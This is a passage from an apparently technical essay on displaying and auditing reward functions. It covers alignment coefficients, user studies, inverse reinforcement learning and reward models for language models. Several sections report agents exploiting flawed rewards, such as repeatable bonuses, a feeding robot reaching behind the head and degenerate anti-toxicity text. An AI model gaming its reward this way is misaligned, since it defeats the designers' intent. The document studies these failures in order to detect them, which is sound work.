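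Clips that stop early can cause the same problem. The theorem assumes that courses go on forever, but the return of an n-step clip still includes γⁿ times the potential of its last state. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole courses that begin and end in the same state. If both also take the same number of steps, the leftover potential cancels. When there is no discount, a shared start and end also makes summed reward and regret give the same order, so people can judge by either.

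### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

To check a ranking, a person can compare the same courses and count how often the reward agrees. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient turns this count into a number:

σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)].

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Unlike the distances in the previous section, it doesn't require a reference reward.

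If a person's preferences over the four corridor courses match T, A scores 1. B orders three pairs as the person does, reverses two, and separates the two courses that the person considers equally bad, so its coefficient is (3 − 2)/√(5 × 6) = 0.18. C scores 0.91 because it differs from the person's ranking only in separating those two courses.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* illustrates the coefficient with a self-driving car. A successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked has 0, and a crash has −50. A risky car that succeeds 90 percent of the time and crashes 10 percent of the time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward therefore ranks the options, from best to worst, as success, risky car, parked car, crash. Most people would rank the parked car above the risky one but agree with the reward on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is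 (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

The test needs the risky car because only a gamble shows whether the crash penalty is large enough. Without that car, the person's ranking would match the reward's exactly, even if the penalty were 1 instead of 50. This reward ranks driving above parking as long as the car crashes on fewer than one drive in six.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied both kinds of comparison to nine published rewards for self-driving cars, which researchers had designed instead of learned. Seven of the nine gave a higher return to a drive that crashes halfway than to leaving the car parked. Knox and colleagues then calculated how often a car could crash before parking became the better choice. Even the strictest reward ranked driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk American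 drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. A single comparison between two imaginary drives exposed a serious fault in most of the others.

A coefficient doesn't show which pairs caused the disagreement. The 0.67 in the driving example comes from one pair out of six, but that pair determines whether an unsafe car goes on the road. C's 0.91 comes from a pair that makes no difference to a fully trained agent. It is probably best to display the disputed pairs along with the number.

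### Choosing between two rewards

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* tested the coefficient on 11 people who work on reinforcement learning. In the task, a small game called Hungry-Thirsty, an agent moves around a 4-by-4 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can't eat while thirsty, and it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger.

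Participants watched clips of 12 episodes, which a domain expert had supposedly ranked. They then chose repeatedly between two rewards, looking for the one that better matched the expert's preferences. A choice counted as a success if agents trained on the chosen reward performed better than agents trained on the other. Everyone worked under three conditions:

| What participants saw | Successful choices | Workload (1 to 7) |
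|---|---|---|
| The two rewards | 65% | 3.19 |
| The rewards and their coefficients | 93% | 1.96 |
| The rewards, their coefficients and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Both improvements in success and both reductions in workload were statistically significant. With the rewards alone, 55 percent of the participants did no better than chance. Six people spent longer on the rewards alone than on the other conditions and still made worse choices, while three others got every choice right with the rewards alone. Most participants liked the version with the plot best, and one said it showed exactly which episodes the reward and the expert ranked differently.

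One pair of rewards from the study shows why the numbers alone were so hard to judge:

| Agent's condition | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −5 | −5 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 0 | 1.5 |
| Thirsty but not hungry | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Neither | 5 | 5 |
| **Steps without hunger after training** | **31.6** | **1.2** |

The two rewards differ in a single entry. In Reward 2, the agent receives 1.5 for every step it spends hungry but not thirsty, and it can probably collect this by staying near the water and never going to eat. Going to eat is risky because the agent may become thirsty far from the water and lose 5 at each step on the way back. Like the 0.15 in B, the 1.5 is a modest reward that the agent can collect again and again. Yet each entry in Reward 2 looks reasonable, since being hungry is worse than being full, and being hungry and thirsty is worst.

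Reward 1 wasn't reliable either. Its agents averaged 31.6 steps without hunger, compared with about 96 for the best possible policy. The standard deviation was 43.2, which would fit about a third of the agents learning to eat regularly and the rest hardly eating at all. The comparison therefore shows that Reward 2 almost always fails and Reward 1 sometimes works.

The small sample is not the only reason to be cautious about the success rates. The "expert" was the game's own scoring rule, which ranked the 12 episodes by the number of steps without hunger. The researchers used the same rule to decide which reward had produced the better agent, so a participant who chose the higher coefficient was relying on the rule that determined the correct answer. The study shows that people can use a good summary of a correct ranking, but a real expert would make mistakes and would need time to rank the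 episodes, which the study didn't count.

### Tuning eight weights

In a later study, a person made the comparisons instead of a scoring rule, and participants had a harder task than choosing between two rewards. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. All participants saw the returns of the two clips in each pair. Six also received the coefficient each time they changed a weight, and the other five were the control group.

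The researchers trained agents on each participant's final reward. Agents landed on the pad 63 percent of the time on average with rewards from the group that saw the coefficient, and 20 percent with rewards from the control group. Average workload was 2.8 and 4.1, respectively. The individual results are less tidy:

| Final coefficient | Saw it while tuning | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | Yes | 99% |
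| 0.76 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.75 | Yes | 60% |
| 0.73 | Yes | 17% |
| 0.68 | No | 0% |
| 0.64 | No | 99% |
| 0.62 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.61 | No | 0% |
| 0.42 | Yes | 0% |
| 0.41 | No | 0% |
| 0.24 | No | 0% |

The control group's 20 percent comes from one person. The difference between the groups has a p-value of 0.042 in a one-sided test and would not have been significant if one more person in the control group had succeeded.

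The coefficient was good at exposing obvious mistakes. Of the three rewards that scored below 0.5, two rewarded the spacecraft for moving away from the pad, and the third gave 20 points for crashing. Between 0.6 and 0.75, the coefficient was a poor predictor of how the agents would perform. A reward that scored 0.68, meaning it ranked about 84 percent of the pairs the same way the researcher did, never produced a landing on the pad, while one that scored 0.62 always did.

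Some of this scatter may come from training. The reward with 0.73 gave 1,000 for a safe landing and 0 for everything else. An agent would rarely land safely by accident, so it would get little guidance on how to do it. The reward also gave the same 1,000 for safe landings away from the pad, so the results don't show which problem mattered more.

The control group saw every return, so they could have counted the agreements by hand. The study therefore measured the benefit of automatic counting, not of seeing how a reward ranks behavior. The reduction in workload is easy to believe for that reason, but a larger study is needed to test the benefit for the trained agents. Participants in both groups needed many attempts, averaging 44 with the coefficient and 50 without it.

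Muslimani and colleagues also had a program choose the weights. It maximized a smooth version of the coefficient, the average of

y × tanh[α(G₁ − G₂)],

where y is 1 if the person preferred the first clip and −1 if they preferred the second, G₁ and G₂ are the returns, and α sets how sharply the score responds to the gap. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 70 percent of the time, about as often as with the rewards of people who saw the coefficient. But a high coefficient is weak evidence for a reward that a program has fitted to the same pairs. A reviewer should calculate it on new ones.

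### How many courses to rank

Ranking 12 episodes requires at most 66 comparisons, while ranking 1,200 would require more than 700,000. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* examined how much a small sample loses. The researchers calculated the coefficients of 54 Hungry-Thirsty rewards from small sets of episodes and compared them with the coefficients from 1,200 episodes. They repeated this 50 times for each size:

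| Episodes in the small set | Average correlation with 1,200 episodes | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.131 |
| 12 | 0.83 | 0.105 |
| 25 | 0.93 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.009 |

This correlation is also Kendall's tau, the measure the coefficient is based on. Ignoring ties, 0.83 means that the small and large sets order about 91 percent of the pairs of rewards the same way. A person who uses 12 episodes to choose between two rewards would therefore choose differently than they would with the large set about one time in eleven. With 25 episodes, this falls to about one time in 28.

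The number of comparisons needed depends on the task. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested how well the coefficient predicted which trained agents a judge would prefer in a realistic racing game. The coefficient became reliable only above a certain number of comparisons. The full set had 400, but the main experiments had collected only 10 per round for at most four rounds, so screening rewards by their coefficients probably helped little in those experiments.

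The 12 episodes and the 1,200 both came from agents that the researchers had partly trained on the game's scoring rule. The high correlation therefore shows that 12 episodes represent those agents' behavior fairly well. Both sets would miss any behavior that none of the agents showed.

### Letting a program find the alternative

A list of ranked episodes also does little to explain why one ranks above another. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, instead show people two short courses of behavior, each with its average reward per step. One is a piece of the agent's recorded behavior, and the other starts in the same state but continues differently. For example, if a car averages 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, a viewer can guess that the reward discourages swerving.

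A program chooses the pair by giving each candidate a score with six parts:

- the difference in reward between the two courses
- how similar they are otherwise
- how much the pair differs from pairs already shown
- how strongly the agent prefers some actions over others in the starting state
- how high the alternative's reward is compared with the original's, as a sign that a trained agent might really behave that way
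- how short both courses are

Wehner and colleagues tried two ways of searching for a high score. The more thorough method treats every state in a recorded episode as a possible starting point and builds the alternative one action at a time. Before each action, it tries several random continuations, scores the resulting pairs and keeps the action that led to the best ones. The faster method departs from the recording three times and then follows the agent's usual policy. The researchers compared both methods with alternatives made of random actions.

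The researchers tested the explanations on a neural network instead of people. The reward came from demonstrations in a simulated burning building, where an agent rescues people and fights the fire. They trained the network on 800 pairs, described by 46 features such as the average distance from an object, to predict the average rewards. They then measured the correlation between its predictions and the actual rewards for pairs it hadn't seen.

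The thorough search gave the most informative pairs, followed by the faster search, with random alternatives far behind. The thorough search took about 15 seconds per pair, compared with 5 for the faster one. Even so, the correlation never exceeded 0.60, so the predictions accounted for at most 36 percent of the variation in reward. Wehner and colleagues suggest that this reward was noisy and that the features may have left out important information.

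The network learned the most from pairs with a large difference in reward, and keeping the courses of behavior short had little effect. The result about length may not apply to people, who can follow only a few changes at once. The experiment covered one reward in one environment, so it mainly shows that a careful search finds better examples than choosing at random.

Showing the average reward per step also creates a problem that the experiment could not reveal. Under B, an agent at Door averages 1 if it leaves at once and (0.15 + 1)/2 = 0.575 if it waits a step first. A viewer would conclude that B favors leaving, although the returns are 1 and 1.05 and the agent will stay. For A, the display could compare one step forward from Start, at −9, with one wait, at 0, and cause a false alarm. Looking for large differences in reward makes such pairs more likely, because large shaping terms create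 large differences. Letting both courses run to the end and showing their returns would solve both problems.

### Behavior that nobody sampled

In the corridor, the four-course ranking shows that B differs from T only because one course includes waiting at Door. Without that course, B ranks the other three exactly as T does, and its coefficient rises from 0.18 to 1. The viewer would then wrongly approve B, however carefully they read the ranking.

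Much larger samples can have the same gap. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained rewards for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons that followed a known true reward. They then tested the learned rewards on new comparisons and trained robots on them:

| Task | New comparisons ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
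|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts brought the spoon toward the mouth from the front. The program learned to reward a lower signed distance, which keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth, so the trained robot moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head. On the recorded attempts, this reward would have had a coefficient of about 0.95. Comparing one attempt at feeding someone with one that reached behind their head would have revealed the mistake, but nobody had a recording of a robot reaching behind the head until one had trained on the reward.

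A sample can also include a failure but compare it with the wrong alternative. *CriticHack* (2026) studies robots that open the wrong drawer. The reward models separated successes from failures well, so they passed the usual check, yet wrong-drawer failures became more common during training, along with successes. Whether an outcome becomes more common depends on whether it scores higher than the robot's other attempts at that stage, many of which are worse failures. *CriticHack* therefore recommends comparing the untrained robot's different outcomes with one another, which correctly predicted the results of all nine studies that tried it. A ranking for viewers should likewise separate the kinds of failure.

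In a small environment, a fixed list of comparisons can rule out every such miss about the best policy. For each state, the comparisons test whether taking a different action first would raise the return, as in the display that uses the intended behavior as its reference. The corridor needs only two comparisons. Hungry-Thirsty has 64 combinations of position, hunger and thirst, with five alternative actions in each, so a single placement of food and water needs 320 comparisons, many more than the 66 that 12 episodes provide.

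The list of comparisons can be shorter if the tester can write down what the person wants. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) constructs such tests, and two comparisons were enough for one grid. One checked that the robot would rather finish than cross more white squares, and the other that it would rather cross white squares than blue ones. When nobody can write the reward down, a program can invent courses of behavior that no agent has taken. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) does this and selects pairs on which candidate rewards disagree. The method worked much better with a small set of features that a language model had chosen for the task. When it varied the environment's raw measurements instead, the candidates often disagreed about irrelevant details.

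Even a complete set of clips is useful only if viewers can see what matters in them. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), two of the researchers watched videos of trained robots and rated whether each had completed its task. The correlation between their ratings and the official scores was 0.78 on simple manipulation tasks but only 0.36 for robots that assist patients. One of those robots, which was supposed to scratch a patient's itch, at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to judge from a video, so a display that asks people to rank such clips should print the force next to each one.

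## Showing what the data leave undecided

Every display described so far starts from a single reward, which a program picked from the many that fit the data. A viewer who studies that reward learns nothing about the others. To convey how much the data leave open, a display has to show the range of rewards that fit.

### Bounds instead of values

Suppose a program watches an optimal demonstrator who always advances through the corridor, and someone fixes the reward at 1 for leaving Door and 0 for entering it. At a discount factor of 0.9, the demonstrations then show only that

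reward for waiting at Start < 0.09 and reward for waiting at Door < 0.1.

T, which has 0 for both waits, is one point in this region, and C, which has a penalty of 3 for waiting at Door, is another. A display that prints 0 for waiting at Door suggests that the demonstrator doesn't mind standing there, but someone who hated it would have walked through the corridor in the same way. The data support only a value less than 0.1.

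Fixing the other two numbers loses nothing here, because potential shaping can give any reward those two values without changing the agent's behavior. After this change, the familiar rewards look like this:

| Reward | Wait at Start | Wait at Door | Best behavior from Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.09 | 0.1 | Anything |
| T and A | 0 | 0 | Advance twice |
| 100T | −8.91 | −9.9 | Advance twice |
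| C | 0 | −3 | Advance twice |
| B | 0 | 0.15 | Enter Door and stay |

For the rewards that fit, the distance below each bound is the return the agent loses by waiting once. At Door, the agent loses 0.1 under T, 3.1 under C and 10 under 100T. The all-zero reward lies on both bounds because the agent loses nothing by waiting under that reward.

Without the two fixed numbers, showing a separate range for each step could cause a false alarm. A display covering only T and A in their original forms would give "1 to 11" for leaving Door and "0 to 1" for waiting there. A viewer might combine a 1 for leaving with a 1 for waiting and expect the agent to stay, since waiting forever would be worth 10. But the agent leaves under both rewards, because the reward that gives 1 for waiting gives 11 for leaving.

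### A distribution over rewards

Bounds work less well when the demonstrator makes mistakes, because a mistaken person could walk straight to Goal under almost any reward. Some rewards just make that walk less likely. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), therefore gives each reward a probability:

P(reward | data) ∝ P(data | reward) × P(reward).

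The last term is the prior, which describes what someone believed before seeing the data. The result is the posterior.

For example, suppose T, B and C are the only candidates and start out equally likely. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β at 1 leaves Door 52 percent of the time under T, 38 percent under B and 96 percent under C. Multiplying and rescaling gives these probabilities:

| Reward | Before any data | After leaving Door once | After leaving five times out of five |
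|---|---|---|---|
| T | 33% | 28% | 5% |
| B | 33% | 20% | 1% |
| C | 33% | 51% | 94% |

C is more probable than T because someone with reward T and a β of 1 would have waited about half the time. With a β of 50, the same five departures leave T at 49 percent and C at 51 percent, and practically rule out B. The display should therefore state the assumed β. Otherwise, a viewer could take the 94 percent as strong evidence that the demonstrator dislikes waiting.

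With more than a few candidates, programs usually have to approximate the posterior, and some approximations are badly overconfident. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) compared two fast methods on 100 random grids, with five short demonstrations in each. For every state, each method gave a range meant to contain the true reward 90 percent of the time. The ranges from the older method, AVRIL, contained it only 52 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the paper's new method.

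AVRIL's results also depended heavily on a setting that controls how closely rewards must agree with the estimated values of actions. When the setting was too low, the posterior went back to the prior, and when it was too high, the posterior shrank toward a single reward. A narrow range can therefore come from a poor setting rather than plentiful data. A display of ranges should show how often the same method's ranges contained the true reward in tests where that reward was known.

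### Uncertainty that changes behavior

In the example, after one observed departure from Door, two rewards drawn at random from the posterior differ 61 percent of the time. They lead to different behavior only 32 percent of the time, because an optimal agent leaves Door under both T and C. Someone who plans to run a fully trained agent in this corridor needs only the 32 percent figure.

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, use this idea to choose which questions to ask people. The standard method picks the question that should most reduce uncertainty about the reward's parameters, even if some of them hardly affect behavior. Ellis and colleagues instead pick the question that should most increase

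average of f(R, R′) over pairs of rewards drawn from the posterior,

where f measures how well two rewards agree. It can be the negative of the EPIC distance, for example, or a measure of whether both rewards predict the same choices. Once all the remaining rewards agree by this measure, further questions have no value, however much the parameters still vary.

Ellis and colleagues tested the method with simulated people on artificial data, a robot arm that feeds a patient, and comments from Reddit. In each case, the program learned a reward in one setting and had to use it in another, such as a different model of robot arm. The method learned better rewards for the new setting than the standard method did, by up to 85 percent. They didn't show anyone the score, but a display could use it to indicate how much the remaining rewards disagree.

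*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar distinction for demonstrations. One version of its method requests the demonstration expected to be most informative about the agent's regret in each state, while another requests the one expected to be most informative about the reward itself.

Measures of total uncertainty can also stay high no matter how many demonstrations we collect in one environment. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that such demonstrations can't reveal shaping, so the posterior can stay wide along shaping directions even though they don't affect behavior in that environment.

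The uncertainty worth showing depends on the conditions the agent will run under. At a discount factor of 0.9, the agent advances twice under every reward inside the corridor's two bounds. At 0.95, it stays at Door if waiting there gives more than 0.05. The display could then read: "Waiting at Door: less than 0.1. The agent leaves if this is below 0.05 and stays if it is above." The two fixed numbers also become assumptions that affect behavior at 0.95, since A no longer leads to the same behavior as T. More demonstrations at 0.9 wouldn't help, but demonstrations at another discount factor could.

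Another option is to show how a policy performs under the least favorable rewards that fit the demonstrations. Bajgar and colleagues calculated each policy's average return over the worst 10 percent of cases, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best policy gets 100 under the true reward. A cautious policy designed for this measure scored 62. The policy that was actually best scored −4, because it crossed states that the demonstrations hardly covered, so a viewer relying on the score could have rejected it. The score is a better guide to how well the data support a policy than to how good the policy is.

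### How much the prior decides

Two analysts who watch the same optimal demonstrator can reach very different posteriors if they start with different priors. Suppose the first considers every reward for waiting at Door between −1 and 1 equally likely, and the second does the same for the range from −10 to 10. The demonstration leaves both with only the values below 0.1, so the average reward is −0.45 for the first analyst and −4.95 for the second. The first assigns a 4.5 percent chance, and the second a 0.5 percent chance, to a reward between 0.05 and 0.1, where the agent would stay at Door at a discount factor of 0.95. More demonstrations of the same walk would not bring their posteriors closer.

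Econometricians know this problem well. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) explains that the posterior concentrates on the set of values that fit as data accumulate, but its shape inside that set can depend on the prior even with unlimited data. Its method can estimate the set itself without a prior on the undetermined quantity. Averaging the compatible rewards into a centroid doesn't avoid the problem, because the centroid depends on how someone limits the set.

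This is a good reason to show the bounds first. Both analysts would report the same 0.1 and see that values from 0.05 to 0.1 are still possible. Probabilities are useful when someone has real knowledge to put into the prior or has to act before better data arrive. A display that includes them should state the prior and preferably show how the answer changes under a second one.

### Auditing a language model

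*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to infer what a language model's training rewarded, by comparing the model's text with text from the same model before that training. In the main test, the training discouraged toxic language, and the true reward came from a toxicity classifier, so the researchers could check their answers against it.

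The audit has three stages. In the first, a program receives pairs of completions of the same prompt, one from before the training and one after, and treats the later one as preferred under the Bradley–Terry model. The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers that the language model uses to represent a text, and the program estimates an average and a variance for each weight.

In the second stage, the researchers add the data in five rounds, using each round's posterior as the next round's prior. They also check how uncertain the reward is for particular texts. In the optional third stage, they train the original model on the average learned reward and compare the result with training on the true reward.

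Bou and colleagues measure ambiguity by the logarithm of the determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix. Here, this is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances, so it falls as the posterior narrows. For Llama-3.2-1B, it fell from −196 after one round of learning to −897 after five, which they call a dramatic reduction in ambiguity.

Llama-3.2-1B represents text with 2,048 numbers. If the reward has one weight for each, a drop of 701 means that a typical weight's standard deviation shrank by only about 16 percent. The reward's accuracy hardly changed: it ranked 76.0 percent of pairs correctly after the single round and 75.2 percent after five.

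The cause of the narrowing is also unclear. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or in five batches. If both versions used the same pairs, the difference must come from the approximation. The measure also counts every weight equally, whether or not it affects behavior.

The learned reward was better at recognizing toxicity than helpfulness. The last column gives the chance that it scores a randomly chosen good text above a randomly chosen bad one:

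| Task | Model | Pairs ranked correctly | Good text scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding toxicity | Llama-3.2-1B | 75.2% | 83% |
| Avoiding toxicity | Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3% | 92% |
| Helpfulness | Llama-3.2-1B | 72.5% | 70% |
| Helpfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | 72.9% | 70% |

The third stage gives the best evidence that the later rounds helped. A model trained on the reward from the first round avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And." Models trained on rewards from later rounds wrote fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as a model trained on the true reward. But this stage requires training an agent and watching what it does, which is the slow check that inspecting a reward was supposed to replace.

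The second stage also includes a warning for unfamiliar texts. The variance of a text's reward correlated at 0.989 with the text's distance from the training data. Much of this correlation probably follows from the formula, because the variance of a weighted sum grows as its features move away from their average. Unusual texts would therefore get high variances even if the posterior were poor. The warning is still useful, but the correlation is weak evidence that the posterior is accurate.

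A test with irrelevant keywords is more convincing. Bou and colleagues inserted them into some prompts and tried to identify the resulting texts in three ways. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Signal | Score |
|---|---|
| Toxicity of the text | 0.55–0.58 |
| Average learned reward | 0.63–0.70 |
| Variance of the learned reward | 0.86–0.88 |

A viewer who saw only the average reward would have missed many of the texts that the variance exposed.

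### Stricter requirements without new data

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) try to narrow the set of compatible rewards without collecting more data. Their method, failure-aware inverse reinforcement learning, selects pairs of texts that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. One version then requires the preferred text in each of these pairs to outscore the other by a larger margin, and another penalizes errors on these pairs more heavily. Patel and colleagues prove that the rewards meeting the stricter margins are a subset of those that met the original ones.

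But a smaller set of rewards doesn't necessarily settle any disagreement about behavior. In the corridor, T makes leaving Door better than waiting by 0.1. Requiring a margin of 0.2 would exclude T but not 2T, which ranks all policies in the same order as T. More generally, any reward that ranks every pair correctly can meet any margins if multiplied by a large enough number.

The margins can exclude whole rankings if the program also limits the size of the reward. The choice of margins then helps determine which rankings remain, although it adds no evidence about which is right. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their method may treat a real near-tie as an error.

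In the experiments, the method improved classification but didn't consistently recover the true reward more accurately. The table gives results for a model trained to avoid toxic language. The middle column shows the chance that the learned reward ranks a good text above a bad one. The last column shows a version of the STARC distance between the learned reward and the true one, where lower is better.

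| Method | Good text scores higher | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, margin-based | 89.4% | 0.686 |
| Standard, maximum-entropy | 88.5% | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware, margin-based, with toxicity labels | 90.4% | 0.669 |
| Failure-aware, maximum-entropy, with toxicity labels | 90.9% | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware, margin-based, without labels | 89.8% | 0.850 |
| Failure-aware, maximum-entropy, without labels | 92.2% | 0.822 |

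In Patel and colleagues' results, both versions without labels ended up farther from the true reward than the standard methods did, although they write that the version without labels had the lowest distance. The distance also varied more between runs for all four failure-aware versions, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the method reduces ambiguity.

The learned rewards were still useful for training. Models trained on a failure-aware reward produced toxic text about 6 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for a standard learned reward and 4 percent for the true reward. Emphasizing difficult pairs may therefore be a good way to train a reward, but the smaller set is weak evidence that the reward is right.

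### Robots that name what they are unsure of

A display can also state uncertainty in one sentence. In Merker and colleagues' first study, the robot told people it was unsure how to handle the distance to a laptop. The program assumes that people attend to some features more than others, so each feature has its own β, which represents that attention. Demonstrations reveal only the product of a feature's β and its weight. If someone paid no attention to the laptop, the β for that distance is zero, and any weight on it fits the demonstrations.

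A language model first removes features that are irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple. To judge whether a remaining feature varies unusually widely, the program compares its variation with that in simulated demonstrations where the demonstrator either pursued the feature or ignored it.

In simulations, asking about the features found this way generally improved the reward faster than asking about random ones. Height above the table was an exception. Even when the simulated demonstrators ignored it, the learned reward could perform well from the start, because movements that were otherwise good also tended to stay low. The robot's uncertainty about the weight on height was justified but hardly affected its behavior.

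The results from the 12 people who taught the real robot supported the hypothesis that messages would lead to better rewards, but not the study's other two hypotheses, that messages would lower workload and that people would prefer them. Workload averaged 25.6 out of 100 with messages, 28.1 without guidance and 28.3 after people watched the robot. Merker and colleagues suggest that workload stayed about the same because everyone had to guide the same arm through the same movement.

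As a side effect of the messages, features that the robot hadn't mentioned varied more in the new demonstrations, which suggests that people paid less attention to them.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaces the extra demonstrations with choices between two movements. The program keeps what it learned about well-demonstrated features, treats all weights for the uncertain ones as equally likely, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It uses this prior to choose questions, so most concern the uncertain features. In simulations, the resulting rewards performed 13.0 percent better than the standard method's after five questions and 11.3 percent better after ten. The largest gain was 30.8 percent, after four questions in one kitchen task.

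Another 12 people answered ten questions for each of two tasks under four conditions, with or without the new prior and with or without a message naming the uncertain feature. Both the prior and the message significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together. The method assumes that after a message people consider only the named feature, so part of the gain may come from how it interprets their answers, as in the first study.

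This time, messages significantly reduced workload, while the prior had no effect on it. People also found the questions easier to answer and their purpose easier to understand. Contrary to two hypotheses, messages didn't significantly improve people's sense that they could express what the robot needed to learn, and people didn't significantly prefer conditions with messages. One participant was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others.

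That participant had identified a real weakness in the method. In simulations where only one feature was uncertain, messages helped at first, but the learned reward got worse as the questions continued. Answers about one feature contain no information about how to balance it against the rest. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the message as the robot learns more, but they haven't tested this.

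### Keeping the display short

Showing uncertainty gives viewers more to read, and Sanneman and Shah found that more information about a reward increased workload. The robot studies suggest that a short message can avoid the extra workload. But neither study showed people a range or a probability, so we can't infer from them how well people would cope with a full posterior.

A reasonable compromise is to list only the uncertain entries that could change behavior in the intended setting. For the corridor, this list would be empty at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.95, it would contain the entries for waiting at Start and waiting at Door.

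A short list may leave out the wrong things. In both studies with people, the robot always named the right feature, which it won't always do in practice. In the second study's simulations, the program sometimes classified a well-demonstrated feature as uncertain, discarded what it had learned about that feature, and started with a worse reward. The program should therefore keep the full set of ranges available, along with the reason for each omission, so that someone can check whether the short list leaves out anything important.

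## Reward models for language models

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single score, r(x, y). The network usually learns from people's choices of the better of two answers to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. A person prefers the higher-scoring answer with probability 73 percent whether the scores are 2 and 1 or 102 and 101.

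### A free constant for every prompt

The probability depends only on r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). If we add some number c(x) to the score of every answer to a prompt, it cancels, and each prompt can have a different c(x). These two reward models therefore fit the same comparisons equally well:

| Prompt | Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a poem | First | 2 | 102 |
| Write a poem | Second | 1 | 101 |
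| Explain a diagnosis | First | 5 | 5 |
| Explain a diagnosis | Second | 3 | 3 |

A viewer who saw only the second model's scores might object that it scores poems far higher than medical advice. That difference would not matter if the scores are only used to choose between answers to the same prompt.

A prompt corresponds to a starting state in the corridor example. People never compare answers to different prompts, so the potential can differ from one prompt to the next.

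*ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strong preferences are, adds that scores are comparable only between answers connected by similar training comparisons. If people compare code only with other code, the data give no basis for comparing its scores with those of answers from another field.

The size of the difference between two rewards is less arbitrary than the additive constant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that pairwise data identify differences in reward. As with other noisy comparisons, how often people make mistakes determines the scale of those differences.

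### From scores to behavior

Training that only maximized the score would push the language model toward whichever answer scores highest. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty for departing from a reference model π_ref, normally the same model before this stage of training:

average score − β × KL(π, π_ref).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the answers the new model π gives. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. In this section, β is the strength of the penalty, so a larger β makes the scores matter less, which is the opposite of its effect in earlier sections.

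To find the best model for one prompt, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. If we put this into the objective, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

β log Z − β × KL(π, π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the new model. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best model.

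Adding c to every score multiplies each numerator, and therefore Z, by exp(c/β), so the constant cancels. Multiplying every score by 2 has the same effect as halving β, which does change the model. Here are the results for two answers that are equally likely under the reference model:

| Scores | β | Shares after training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 1 | 73% and 27% |
| 102 and 101 | 1 | 73% and 27% |
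| 4 and 2 | 1 | 88% and 12% |
| 4 and 2 | 2 | 73% and 27% |
| 2 and 1 | 0.1 | 99.995% and 0.005% |

The trained model's behavior also depends on the reference probabilities. If the answer scoring 2 had a reference probability of 1 percent, its share at β = 1 would rise to just 2.7 percent. A viewer therefore can't predict what the trained model will do from a list of scores without also knowing β and each answer's reference probability.

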